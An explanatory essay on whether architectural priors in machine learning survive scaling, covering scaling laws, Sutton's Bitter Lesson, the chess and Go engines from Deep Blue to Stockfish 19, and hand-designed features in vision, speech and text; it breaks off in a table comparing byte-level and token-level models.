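# Whether built-in structural priors have survived scaling in machine learning

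## What is a structural prior, and what would it mean for one to survive scaling?

A structural prior is an assumption about a problem that designers build into a learning system before training. They can encode it in the input features, the system's architecture, or the pattern of connections between its parts. For instance, many image networks apply the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture because their designers assumed that a cat in the top left corner looks like a cat in the bottom right.

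Such assumptions helped a lot when data and computing power were scarce. Both have since grown by many orders of magnitude, and researchers disagree about how this has affected the value of built-in structure. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that built-in structure tends to lose in the long run, but other researchers have measured cases where it helps more as systems grow. The disagreement matters for AI safety because some safety proposals work only on particular architectures, and so depend on developers continuing to use those architectures.

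### Training, compute and the transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, a training program feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in its training text. Compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A standard language model needs roughly six operations per parameter for each training token, so the compute for N parameters and D tokens is about C = 6ND.

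Most current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the step at which tokens exchange information. For each token, the layer computes a weight on every other token it may draw on, based on the contents of both, then adds in a blend of their vectors in those proportions. A token can draw on others at any distance, so a transformer assumes rather little about which words matter to which. But it does have some built-in structure. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* that attention without added position markers treats its input as an unordered set.

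### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A structural prior is one source of inductive bias, and the training procedure and a penalty on large parameters are others. Tom Mitchell defined inductive bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, a definition quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025). He showed that a learner with no bias can do no better than memorise. For example, infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, and the points alone give no reason to prefer one. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, as summarised in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), any learner will generalise better on some problems and worse on others.

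Some structural priors are hard constraints, which the trained model cannot violate whatever the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses convolution as the standard example. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. It can be made from a fully connected network by removing the long-range connections and forcing the remaining ones to share parameters across positions. This leaves far fewer parameters, and no setting of them can give one corner of the image its own detector.

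A soft preference leaves every solution available but favours some of them. Wilson's example is a polynomial with terms up to the 15th power and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data follow a more complicated curve, the fit uses the higher terms. Across three test problems and a range of dataset sizes, this penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic (a hard constraint) and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. Wilson takes this as an argument against hard constraints in general. Curve fitting seems like limited evidence for such a broad claim, but the distinction between soft preferences and hard constraints is useful.

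### What a correct prior saves and what a wrong one costs

A correct prior reduces the data a model needs because it rules out wrong answers in advance. For symmetries, the reduction is known exactly, at least in kernel regression, a simpler kind of learner that neural networks resemble under some conditions. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) proved in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* that building in a finite set of symmetries multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the set. A square has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip), so if a problem shares all of them, building them in makes 1,000 examples as useful as 8,000 would be without them.

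Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, can help more because they lower the dimension of the problem, d. In this setting, the error falls with the number of examples n as n^(-s/(s + d/2)), where s measures how smooth the target is. With s = 6, reducing d from six to three changes the rate from n^(-0.67) to n^(-0.80), so the advantage grows with every added example. These gains are best cases. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the number of symmetries limits the saving, and that a learner may approach that limit slowly.

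A wrong prior causes errors that more data cannot fix. Suppose a digit classifier is built to give the same answer when an image is turned upside down. This works for 0 and 8, but it leaves the classifier unable to tell 6 from 9. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower bound on the error that such a mismatch causes. In its smallest example, the symmetry swaps two inputs that have different correct labels, one appearing 30% of the time and the other 40%. The model must give both the same label, so even if it gets the more common one right, it errs at least 30% of the time, however large it is and however long it trains.

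Turning a hard constraint into a preference removes the floor that the constraint puts on error when it doesn't hold exactly. Wilson describes a 2021 method, residual pathway priors, that does this for symmetry constraints. It often matched the hard version where the symmetry was exact, and clearly beat it where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that gives a model's error as a function of compute, data or parameters. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted

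L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these penalties, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted values as A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16. Doubling the parameters would cut the size penalty by a fifth. The second decimals are unreliable because, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the original fitting run had stopped too early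 and rounding had biased the published numbers. A refit of the same data moved β from 0.28 to 0.37.

If developers pick the best mix of N and D at each budget, the formula reduces to E plus a single term that falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15 using the published values. At that rate, halving the removable part of the loss takes roughly 90 times the compute.

The compute multiplier between two architectures is how many times more compute one needs than the other to reach the same error. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) plot this multiplier against compute budget. A flat line means the architectures' scaling laws differ only in the constant factor, while a sloped line means their exponents differ.

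### Three things a prior can do to the curve

Weight sharing changes only the constant in the scaling law, at least on fresh data. A looped transformer shares weights by running the same block of layers several times, which assumes that the problem calls for repeating one kind of step. Chen and colleagues compared a block run twice with two blocks with separate parameters. The shared version needed about 1.08 times as much compute at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.06 times as much at 10^20, so the extra compute stayed proportionally small and did not grow over that range.

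A locality prior worsened the scaling exponent for text. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at several sizes. One replaced attention with lightweight convolutions, which mix each token with a window of neighbours. At the smallest size, the convolutional model nearly matched the standard transformer, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.47. At the largest size, its loss was 1.75 against 1.49, even though it used more compute per pass. The fitted slope of performance against compute was 0.32 for the convolutions and 0.54 for the transformer. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the slopes can be used to rank the architectures but are not comparable with the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues.

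Building in rotational symmetry improved the scaling exponent for networks that predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured a compute exponent of 0.14 for networks without the symmetry and 0.40 for those with the richest version of it. At these exponents, ten times the compute cuts the error by 28% and 60%, respectively.

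Researchers disagree about how often architectural changes alter the scaling exponent. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic mechanisms, such as the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, fix the exponents of today's language models, and that architecture changes only the coefficients. Chen and colleagues report that two modifications of the transformer did change the exponent. Adding layers partway through training had the larger effect, with the multiplier over a standard transformer rising from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.55 at 10^20. From fits on a second dataset, they project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs, the scale of a modern training run. The other modification, which changes how blocks connect, lost its exponent gain when they reused the standard transformer's training settings, so older comparisons may have missed such effects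 because of poor tuning.

Both sides could be roughly right. The multiplier does grow, but slowly, from 1.3 to 2.7 over seven orders of magnitude, and Liu and Gore's argument does not cover networks that predict forces between atoms. The convolution result is harder to reconcile with their view, unless models without attention fall outside the class they describe.

### A worked crossover

A crossover is the amount of compute or data at which a method that was behind catches up. Suppose a hypothetical structured method has error 1.0 × C^-0.10 and an unstructured one has error 1.5 × C^-0.15, where C is compute. The unstructured method has 50% more error at C = 1 but improves faster. Their errors are equal when C^0.05 = 1.5, so the crossover is at C = 1.5^20, or about 3,300 units of compute.

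| Compute C | Structured error | Unstructured error | Compute the unstructured method needs to match the structured one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 15 times as much |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 3.2 times as much |
| 3,325 | 0.44 | 0.44 | the same |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 times as much |

If both methods instead have the exponent 0.10 and the constants stay the same, the unstructured error is 1.5 times the structured error at every budget. To match the structured method's error, the unstructured method always needs 1.5^10, or about 58, times the budget. A prior that changes only the constant can therefore still save a lot of money.

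A wrong hard constraint makes a crossover certain if the unstructured method's error keeps falling towards zero. If the structured method's error also has a floor of 0.3, as in Wang and colleagues' example, the unstructured method will eventually overtake it, even with a worse exponent.

Crossovers are very sensitive to the exponents. In the invented example, the gap between exponents is 0.05. If it were 0.06, the lines would meet at about 860 units, and if it were 0.04, at about 25,000. Real exponents are at least that uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for scaling laws that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model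 Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the Hoffmann formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated. A crossover within the range of actual experiments is decent evidence, but one that appears only in the extrapolation is closer to a guess.

### Two tests of survival

Which method is best with unlimited compute is a different question from which is best at the budget people have, and many arguments about priors confuse the two. In the invented example, the unstructured method is better with unlimited compute, but a lab with 1,000 units should still use the structured one. Tay and colleagues warn that novel architectures are risky for expensive runs, but they also say that people who will never train billions of parameters can do fine with biases suited to small budgets. Budgets also grow, so the right choice this year can be the wrong one three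 years from now.

Whether a structural prior helps also depends on whether data or compute is scarce. Weight sharing required extra compute when Chen and colleagues had fresh text to train on. They then made ten passes over a fixed set of 100 million tokens. In that setting, running the shared block more times matched the best loss they could reach by enlarging the model, with 2.2 times less compute.

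"Survive" therefore needs more than a yes or no. A prior can meet one of five fates:

- Kept: developers still build the structure in at the largest scales they train.
- Softened: the hard constraint becomes a preference that enough data can override, as with Wilson's penalised polynomial.
- Moved into the data or the loss: designers still hold the belief but express it during training. They might train on rotated copies of each example (data augmentation) or add a penalty for breaking the symmetry. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) cites a scheme with four entry points for prior knowledge: the training data, the set of allowed solutions, the learning algorithm and the final choice among solutions. The move can lose something on the way, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that a symmetry penalty left the compute exponent where it was.
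- Dropped: developers remove the structure and put nothing in its place, leaving the model to learn whatever regularity there is.
- Revived: developers bring back a structure they had dropped, for example because a different resource has become scarce or because someone has found a cheaper way to build it.

When designers soften a structural prior or move it out of the architecture, the system still reflects their assumption but is no longer guaranteed to satisfy it. That may be acceptable if the goal is to reduce prediction error. But if a safety method is valuable only because its architecture makes certain behavior impossible, losing the guarantee amounts to losing the prior.

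## What does the bitter lesson claim, and do chess and Go support it?

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that most AI researchers have worked as if the compute available to them were fixed, even though the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. If compute were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But within a few years far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead.

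Sutton bases the lesson on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps at first, and researchers enjoy it.
3. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up search (trying out many possible actions) and learning.

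Sutton concedes that human knowledge and scaling need not conflict. In practice, he says, they compete for researchers' time, people become attached to one or the other, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. Only the last reason is about the systems themselves. In the terms of the previous section, he predicts a crossover in every field, but he gives no exponents or budgets for estimating when each would occur.

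In the essay, "human knowledge" includes both structural priors and knowledge learned from examples people made. Sutton does not reject all structure. He writes approvingly that modern vision networks use only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Yet near the end he lists space and symmetries among the things designers should not build in. Convolution makes assumptions about both, so it is hard to tell from the essay which structure is acceptable.

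Sutton also cites speech recognition and computer vision, but his claim is easier to check in chess and Go because programs can play each other thousands of times.

### Deep Blue

A classical chess program has two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search explores possible sequences of moves, and the evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence to estimate who is winning. Most strong programs used alpha-beta search, which skips any sequence that provably cannot change the choice of move.

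IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Sutton presents this as a win for massive search over the approach of researchers who wanted to use the special structure of chess. The search was massive. Hsu, who designed the machine, reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that it had 480 custom chess chips and evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak.

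But Deep Blue also relied on a great deal of chess knowledge, as the scientist Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on Sutton's essay. Its evaluation used roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. For example, a rook is usually worth less when a pawn blocks its path, but Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open path if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Its designers considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid, which seems right. The match is good evidence that search scales, but weak evidence about whether chess knowledge had stopped helping.

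### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Go is a better test because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built versions of one program with and without human knowledge. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. The move network first learned to predict human experts' moves. The program also used hand-made features and judged positions partly by playing fast simulated games to the end.

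Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then removed the human games, the hand-made features and the fast simulated games. Their AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and trained in a loop:

1. For a board position, one network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a predicted result, v.
2. A Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, favouring moves that look good or that it has rarely tried, and produces better move probabilities, π.
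3. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.

The loss that training minimises is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third is a small penalty on large parameters. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better targets, so the program can use compute to improve its play without human examples.

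AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The team also trained a network with the same architecture on human games. That network played better at first and predicted professionals' moves more accurately throughout, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. This is close to a controlled comparison, and the result fits the pattern Sutton describes. Learning from scratch did delay some basic skills, since AlphaGo Zero mastered "ladders", capture sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

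A version called AlphaGo Master helps show how much removing human knowledge contributed. It had the new architecture and training method, but it began training on human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

| Program | Human games and hand-made features | New architecture and training method | Elo |
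|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | no | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | no | yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which still used human knowledge, was already 1,119 points above Lee. AlphaGo Zero, which did not use that knowledge, was rated another 327 points higher and beat Master 89–11, though training length may account for part of that gap. The Go record therefore gives stronger support to Sutton's claim that search and learning win than to his claim that human knowledge gets in the way.

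### AlphaZero and the knowledge that remained

AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the exact rules, the scoring system, a network shaped to the 19 × 19 grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They used all eight symmetries to augment the data.

AlphaZero, a more general version, dropped the augmentation because chess lacks these symmetries. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained it separately on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost identical settings (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Each training run used 5,000 of Google's neural-network chips to generate self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

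| Game | Opponent | Time to overtake an earlier program | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days | 8 hours (to pass AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The Go result shows that a program can win without using the symmetries, but they may still be useful, since AlphaZero trained on batches twice as large for the same number of steps.

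Convolution is a structural prior that fits chess badly. Silver and colleagues note that it suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on adjacent points. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its rank, and a queen can cross the board in one move. At this scale, the mismatch did not stop the convolutional network from beating Stockfish.

AlphaZero is general only in its method. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

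### Stockfish after AlphaZero

Stockfish, the free chess engine that AlphaZero defeated, then had a hand-written evaluation. It described a position by a list of features φ(s), such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and added them up with weights w:

v(s, w) = φ(s)·w

Developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. AlphaZero replaced all of this with a learned network and beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. But the two programs ran on very different hardware, so the match did not compare them at equal compute.

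The hand-written approach had not reached its limit when Stockfish lost to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's score of 64 points out of 100 implies a lead of about 100 Elo. Two years later, the Stockfish developers reported that version 11, which still had no neural network, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost. The two figures come from different opponents and conditions, so they do not show that version 11 would have beaten AlphaZero.

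Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network to evaluate positions in August 2020 but kept the alpha-beta search. The network, called NNUE (short for "efficiently updatable neural network"), is small enough to run on ordinary processors. Its inputs describe where the pieces stand, and because a typical move changes few of them, the program recomputes only part of the network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo over 60,000 fast games and 89 Elo in a test with more processing power. Because the new evaluation was slower, Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second as before, though still 500 times as many as Leela Chess Zero, another neural-network engine, according to the Chess.com report *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

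For three years the developers kept the hand-written evaluation in the program without improving it. They deleted it in July 2023, and the build without it, *Stockfish 2023071120* (2023), is dated 11 July. By then the program used it only in positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where speed mattered more than accuracy. In an explanation reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers said that it made up about 25% of the code and was no longer important for strength. The Elo loss from deleting it was 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 in three tests of 100,000 games each. The first official release without it, *Stockfish 16.1* (2024), came out in February 2024 and was up to 27 Elo stronger than its predecessor because of other changes.

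Those small losses measure what the old hand-written evaluation still added alongside a network. Replacing the network with that evaluation weakens the engine far more. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, ran Stockfish 16 with each evaluation and found a gap of 295 rating points. Jörg Oster, a participant in the same discussion, objected that developers had tuned the search to suit the network. The objection has some force, because three years of improvements to the search had barely helped the hand-written evaluation. Another participant noted that it was rated 3484 inside Stockfish 16, against 3470 in the last version built around it. The old evaluation fell behind partly because developers had stopped working on it.

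Some users regretted the deletion for a different reason. The old evaluation could print separate scores for features such as king safety, mobility and passed pawns. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user called the network a black box, and another said that grandmasters found it useful to compare the two evaluations. The developers removed this readable component because maintaining it took work, even though removing it made the engine very slightly weaker.

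### Designed features return as inputs

In 2023 the developers wrote that their hope of using the old evaluation to find new inputs for the network "did not materialize", but two years later they added hand-designed inputs. The developer sscg13 (2025) describes these "threat inputs", which encode which pieces attack which others, in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*. One test measured a gain of about 14 Elo. The old evaluation also had a term for threats, but its designers fixed how a threat affected the score. The new inputs revive that prior in a softer form, because they only identify the threats and training determines what each is worth.

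The trend has continued with Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, which dropped redundant threat inputs and added new ones for pairs of pawns. Its developers report that it is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, though they also changed the training, and that it still consistently wins championships. They trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored. Leela belongs to the AlphaZero line, so the leading chess engine now evaluates positions using what a general learning method produced, combined with a search and inputs that people designed for chess.

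| Built-in knowledge | Stockfish in 2017 | AlphaZero | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess | kept | kept | kept |
| Tree search | alpha-beta, with chess-specific shortcuts | general Monte Carlo search | alpha-beta |
| Inputs | hand-made features | pieces on a grid | piece positions, threats and pawn pairs |
| Worth of each feature | partly set by hand | learned | learned |

### Where the human design went

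The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's 2019 essay within days in *A Better Lesson*. Brooks argued that machine learning moves human ingenuity to other places, such as the choice of architecture, the training data and special-purpose chips, and that an honest comparison would count all the resources used. He added that a vision network without convolution would have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in an image, which would take many times the computation.

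AlphaGo Zero offers some support for Brooks, because part of its strength came from people's design choices. When Silver and colleagues trained different architectures on the same set of games, switching to a residual network (one whose layers add corrections to their input) gained over 600 Elo, and merging the two networks into one gained about another 600. But residual networks came from image recognition, and neither change encodes anything about Go. Sutton can accept both, because he wants designers to build general methods for discovering knowledge. Stockfish's threat inputs are harder for him to accept, because they encode a fact about chess and helped an engine that already had billions of training positions.

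Nielsen's main objection is about timing. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Nielsen admits that he has no evidence, but guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten an AlphaZero-style program in 1997. That seems likely, since AlphaZero needed thousands of specialised chips even two decades later. If so, a team choosing a method in 1997 would have been right to build in chess knowledge, even if Sutton is right about the long run.

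### Sutton on language models

Sutton doubts that the bitter lesson is a reason to build larger language models, although many people cite it as one. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it "an interesting question" whether these models are an example of the lesson. They use massive computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge through their training text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. He also described the lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next.

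Patel suggested starting with a language model and then training it on experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is always possible but has always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked into that approach. AlphaGo Master is a partial counterexample. It learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. It lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, but it also kept hand-made features, so the loss cannot be attributed to the human games alone.

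Go also has exact rules, so a program can generate unlimited games and score each one correctly. Most uses of language can't be scored this way. Patel pointed to mathematics, where answers can be right or wrong and language models had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. But this distinction weakens his own best examples, because in chess and Go, too, the rules determine every consequence.

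## What happened to hand-designed features in speech, vision, text and tables?

Just as chess programmers wrote rules for scoring a position, experts in other fields designed features, which are numbers computed from raw data and given to a learning system as input. This work, called feature engineering, was a large part of applied machine learning until the early 2010s. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe the history of AI as one in which learned components replaced hand-made ones. Their examples include image features and grammar-based language processing, and they set out to make the same change for tables. The pattern is real, but in most of these fields some hand-designed step remained in use long after the rest had been replaced.

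### How a hand-designed image feature works

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) in 2005 to detect pedestrians in photographs. It turns an image into a list of numbers in four steps:

1. At each pixel, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour, and the brightness above from the brightness below. Suppose the differences are 40 and 30. The gradient then has strength √(40² + 30²) = 50 and points at an angle of about 37°.
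2. Divide the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels. Each cell keeps nine totals, one for every 20° of angle. The pixel in the example splits its strength between the two nearest totals, adding about 33 to the one centred on 30° and 17 to the one centred on 50°.
3. Group the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 × 2 and rescale the 36 numbers in each block to a standard overall size.
4. Join the blocks into one list. A window of 64 × 128 pixels gives 105 blocks, or 3,780 numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to decide whether the window contains a person.

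Each step builds in an assumption about images. Taking differences removes overall brightness, rescaling removes contrast, and adding up strengths over a cell makes small shifts irrelevant. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), another popular feature, uses similar histograms around selected points. It first turns each patch to a standard orientation, so rotating the photograph changes the result very little.

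### AlexNet

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program made five guesses per photograph and was marked wrong if none was correct. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined classifiers built on hand-designed features such as SIFT. The winning entry averaged seven networks, some of which had trained on extra images, but a single network still had an error rate of about 18%.

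Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton kept some built-in structure in AlexNet. They used five convolutional layers and augmented the data with shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. Many of the detectors in the network's first layer came to respond to edges at particular angles, much like the gradients in HOG. HOG's focus on edges was therefore right, and its mistake, if it was one, was in fixing by hand everything it computed from them.

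### The old speech pipeline and its replacement

A traditional speech recogniser had several separately designed parts. The first converted sound into cepstral features, which summarise the shape of the frequency spectrum in each short slice of audio. A dictionary listed the phonemes (basic speech sounds) in each word. A hidden Markov model represented speech as a sequence of unseen states, usually about three per phoneme, each with its own probabilities of producing different features. The recogniser searched for the sequence of words that best explained the audio.

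The Chinese company Baidu replaced most of this with one network. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) trained it to turn a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, directly into letters, without a phoneme dictionary. The system got 16.0% of words wrong on a standard test of telephone conversations, the best published result at the time. On the team's own noisy test set, its error was 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for the best commercial system.

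Some of the expertise in handling noise moved into the training data. Earlier systems had special components to handle noise, whereas Hannun and colleagues added recorded noise to clean speech. They needed many different noise recordings, because a network trained repeatedly on the same noise might memorise it and subtract it. They also played loud noise through headphones to the people they were recording, because people change their pitch and inflection in noisy places.

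The network still relied on a separate language model, trained on 220 million phrases, to correct its spelling. For example, it transcribed one question as "arther n tickets for the game", which the language model helped correct to "are there any tickets for the game". *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reported recognisers for English and Mandarin that required essentially no expert knowledge of either language.

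### The spectrogram front end

Many speech systems still begin with a hand-designed transformation. The usual version is the log-mel spectrogram, which spaces frequencies according to human hearing. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) gives the standard conversion from a frequency f in hertz:

mel(f) = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Going from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, while going from 4,000 to 4,100 covers only 24. The features therefore preserve more detail at low frequencies, where people hear small differences better.

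Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, uses this front end. According to *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026), Whisper takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds, measures the power at each frequency, adds up the power within each of 80 mel-spaced bands and takes the logarithm of each sum. For audio sampled 16,000 times per second, this only halves the number of values, so compression alone is a weak reason to keep the front end.

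Developers still use hand-designed features in audio models trained on very large datasets. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the audio encoder in Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni was trained on 20 million hours of audio and takes filter-bank features as input, which are the energies in a fixed set of frequency bands. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of input, with 128 bands, for a dedicated speech recogniser.

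Google has now released a model that takes raw sound instead of log-mel features. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that the 12-billion-parameter version discards the 305-million-parameter audio encoder. This version cuts the sound into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 samples and maps each chunk into the language model with a single learned projection. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) notes that the model's 48 transformer layers do all the later processing. The separate Gemma 4 speech encoder that *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) examines still takes log-mel features.

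A small controlled comparison suggests why both approaches survive. *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (2026) changed only the front end of a recogniser. When the networks were trained only on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences, filter-bank features gave fewer errors on nearly every class of speech sound. When the networks were first trained on a larger collection of recordings, the raw-waveform version did better on most classes. This crossover occurred at a tiny scale compared with 20 million hours, so it can't explain why Qwen kept filter banks. A likelier explanation is that the features discard little that a recogniser needs, so removing them gains little. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) offers some support for this, since its generic learned front end came to behave in ways consistent with long-established findings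 about speech.

### Why parsers went and tokenisers stayed

Older language systems also worked in stages. A tagger labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, a parser worked out the grammatical structure of the sentence, and later components used features such as the subject of each verb. Mistakes spread from one stage to the next. If the tagger labelled "duck" as a noun in "I saw her duck", the parser could not recover the reading in which she lowered her head.

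Taggers and parsers also depended on text that linguists had annotated by hand. The best-known English collection had around a million words. Predicting the next token needs no annotation, so Chinchilla could train on 1.4 trillion tokens. Language models trained this way learn a lot about grammar, so developers could drop the parser without losing the knowledge it supplied.

The tokeniser makes a much weaker assumption, that frequent strings of characters are useful units. The usual method is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with individual bytes (an English letter takes one byte) and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. In the text "low low lower", it might first merge "l" and "o" into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low". It stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports that this size has grown from about 50,000 tokens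 in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Gemma 3, and that most current open models use byte-level BPE or a similar tokeniser.

Developers fit the tokeniser before training the language model, and that training cannot change it. But the tokeniser makes sequences roughly four times shorter, which saves a lot of compute because the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the length. Habit probably also helps keep tokenisers in use. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes BPE's dominance partly to fast existing software and partly to the influence of early open models that used it.

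### Models that read bytes

Researchers compare token-based and byte-based models using a common measure, bits per byte. This is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared plain transformers on bytes and on BPE tokens at equal compute, with up to 1.2 billion parameters and 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. It tested ordinary models, which predict text from left to right, and masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden positions in any order.

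| Type of model | Bits per byte | Compute with BPE (FLOPs) | Compute with bytes (FLOPs) | Compute multiplier for bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1.0 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^20 | 7.9 |
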